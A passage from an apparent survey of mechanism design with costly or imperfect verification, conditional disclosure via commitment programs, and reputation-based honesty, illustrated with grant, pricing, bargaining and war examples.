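The rule is strategy-proof because neither Jack nor Jill can gain by lying. If Jill claims less than 40, Jack gets the grant whatever he says. If she claims more, he can win only by making the higher claim, which the foundation will check. Jill can win only if she passes a check.

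Ben-Porath and colleagues found that when parties have different prospects, the favorite should be someone who is expensive to check, likely to do a lot of good, or fairly predictable. Still, in one of their examples the favorite wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the other party's claim is almost always above the threshold. Erlanson and Kleiner later gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2019).

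The foundation has to keep checking even though everybody tells the truth under this rule. Skipping a check once the claims are in would save 8, but if Jack and Jill learn that the foundation skips checks, both will claim 100.

The designer may learn the truth only after awarding the prize, and may be able to take back only part of its value. For this case, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, found that with many competitors, the designer should draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it. Those below the threshold need some chance of winning because otherwise they would gain by lying. For example, if the penalty takes 60% of the prize's value, a liar who wins keeps 40%, so a party below the threshold will lie unless its chance of winning is at least 40% of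 that of a party above it.

### Tests that liars sometimes pass

Real checks are rarely perfect. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, studied a designer who hears a party's claim, gives that party one pass-fail test, and then makes a decision. A party can always fail on purpose, for example by leaving a question blank, so the designer can't reliably identify less able parties by rewarding failure.

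Suppose half of a shop's customers are students who value an item at $60, and the rest value it at $100. Without a test, the shop does best by charging everyone $60. Now suppose it offers the $60 price only to students, asks anyone who claims it for proof, and refuses to sell to those who fail. Every student can pass this test. If other customers have a 25% chance of passing, a non-student who claims the discount gains $10 on average, which is a quarter of the $40 saving. The shop can therefore charge non-students $90 without giving them a reason to lie. The better the test, the closer this price gets to $100.

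Ball and Kattwinkel also show how to compare tests. Suppose students pass one test 90% of the time and non-students 20%, and on a second test the rates are 60% and 30%. The shop could give the first test and ignore a third of the passes, chosen at random. Students would then pass 60% of the time, as on the second test, but non-students would pass only 13%. The first test is therefore better for checking a claim to be a student, whatever the shop wants to do with the result. If every possible claim has a best test in this sense, the designer can always use it to check that claim.

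They also restore the revelation principle by separating what a party says from the test it takes. In the grant example, B applicants can admit to being B, and the foundation can give them the test for A applicants.

When agents report their own performance, it is much harder to keep their reports truthful with minimal checking if the checks are noisy. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) obtains truthful mechanisms for noisy checks from scoring rules, formulas under which an honest estimate earns the highest average score. These mechanisms require fairly little checking but aren't necessarily the best possible.

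### Disclosing only if the other side cooperates

A party may have proof that would help both sides but refuse to show it because the other side could misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first offers a division without knowing how strong the second's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong opponent would accept, and a strong opponent fights. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So it keeps them out, and the countries fight a war that both would rather avoid.

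Now suppose each side can make a binding commitment that depends on the other's. The second country admits inspectors only if the first has committed to offering an agreed division and leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments let the parties reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including efficient ones, provided that each party expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

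If a buyer and a seller must both prove their values, neither needs an information rent to tell the truth, which removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. When the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, they can make every worthwhile trade at a price halfway between the two and share an average gain of 1/6, instead of at most 9/64.

The commitments could be computer programs that read each other. But if Jack's program discloses only when Jill's does, and hers only when his does, each could go on simulating the other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this by making each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. The programs use a shared random signal, so they stop simulating at the same point. A cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but if the programs cooperate this way with a probability of 1%, the cheat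 can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The method requires each side to verify the other's private information and confirm that the program it reads controls the other's behavior. Each side must also show its program without revealing its values. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the values in a separate part of the code, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a sealed environment that reports only the agreed results. They acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and commitment abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitments may be incompatible. The parties must also agree on which efficient outcome to aim for, and each will prefer a different one.

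### A record of honest reports

Even when nobody can check a claim in advance, the truth may come out later, so a party that wants further deals has a reason to be honest. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled how someone whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

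Suppose Jack and Jill expect to divide five pies, worth 100, 100, 1,000, 100 and 100. If both report honestly, each gets half of every pie, but Jack can get 99% of a pie by lying. Jill finds out after each deal whether he lied, and if he did, she never deals with him again. If Jack is ruthless, he tells the truth about the first two pies, because lying would lose him his chance at the third. He then lies about the third and takes 990. If he lied only about the last pie, he would get 500 + 50 + 99 = 649 from the last three pies.

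Jill therefore learned nothing about the third deal from Jack's honesty in the first two. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same pattern in earlier models, in which advisors typically build trust and then destroy it by exploiting it.

Starting with small deals exposes liars who are too impatient to wait for a large one. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied repeated cheap talk in which one side controls the stakes and only the listener knows how far their interests conflict. In the equilibria they focus on, the stakes grow over time if the potential conflict is large.

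To protect herself from a patient liar, Jill has to compare what Jack could gain from a lie with what he would lose afterwards. She could split the large pie into ten deals of 100 and check his honesty after each. He would then lie only in the last deal, so she would lose 49 instead of 490. If the deals have no fixed end and there is always at least a 49.5% chance of another, he never gains by lying about pies of equal size. For a large deal that she can't split, she could ask for a deposit that he forfeits if he lies. In the example, a deposit of 341 is enough.

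She could also save her inspections for large deals. If Jack has no future deals to lose and the penalty is fixed at 200, an inspector must catch 16.4% of lies about a pie of 100, but 41% of lies about a pie of 1,000. Jack must not be able to return under a new name, or he could escape his record after every large lie.
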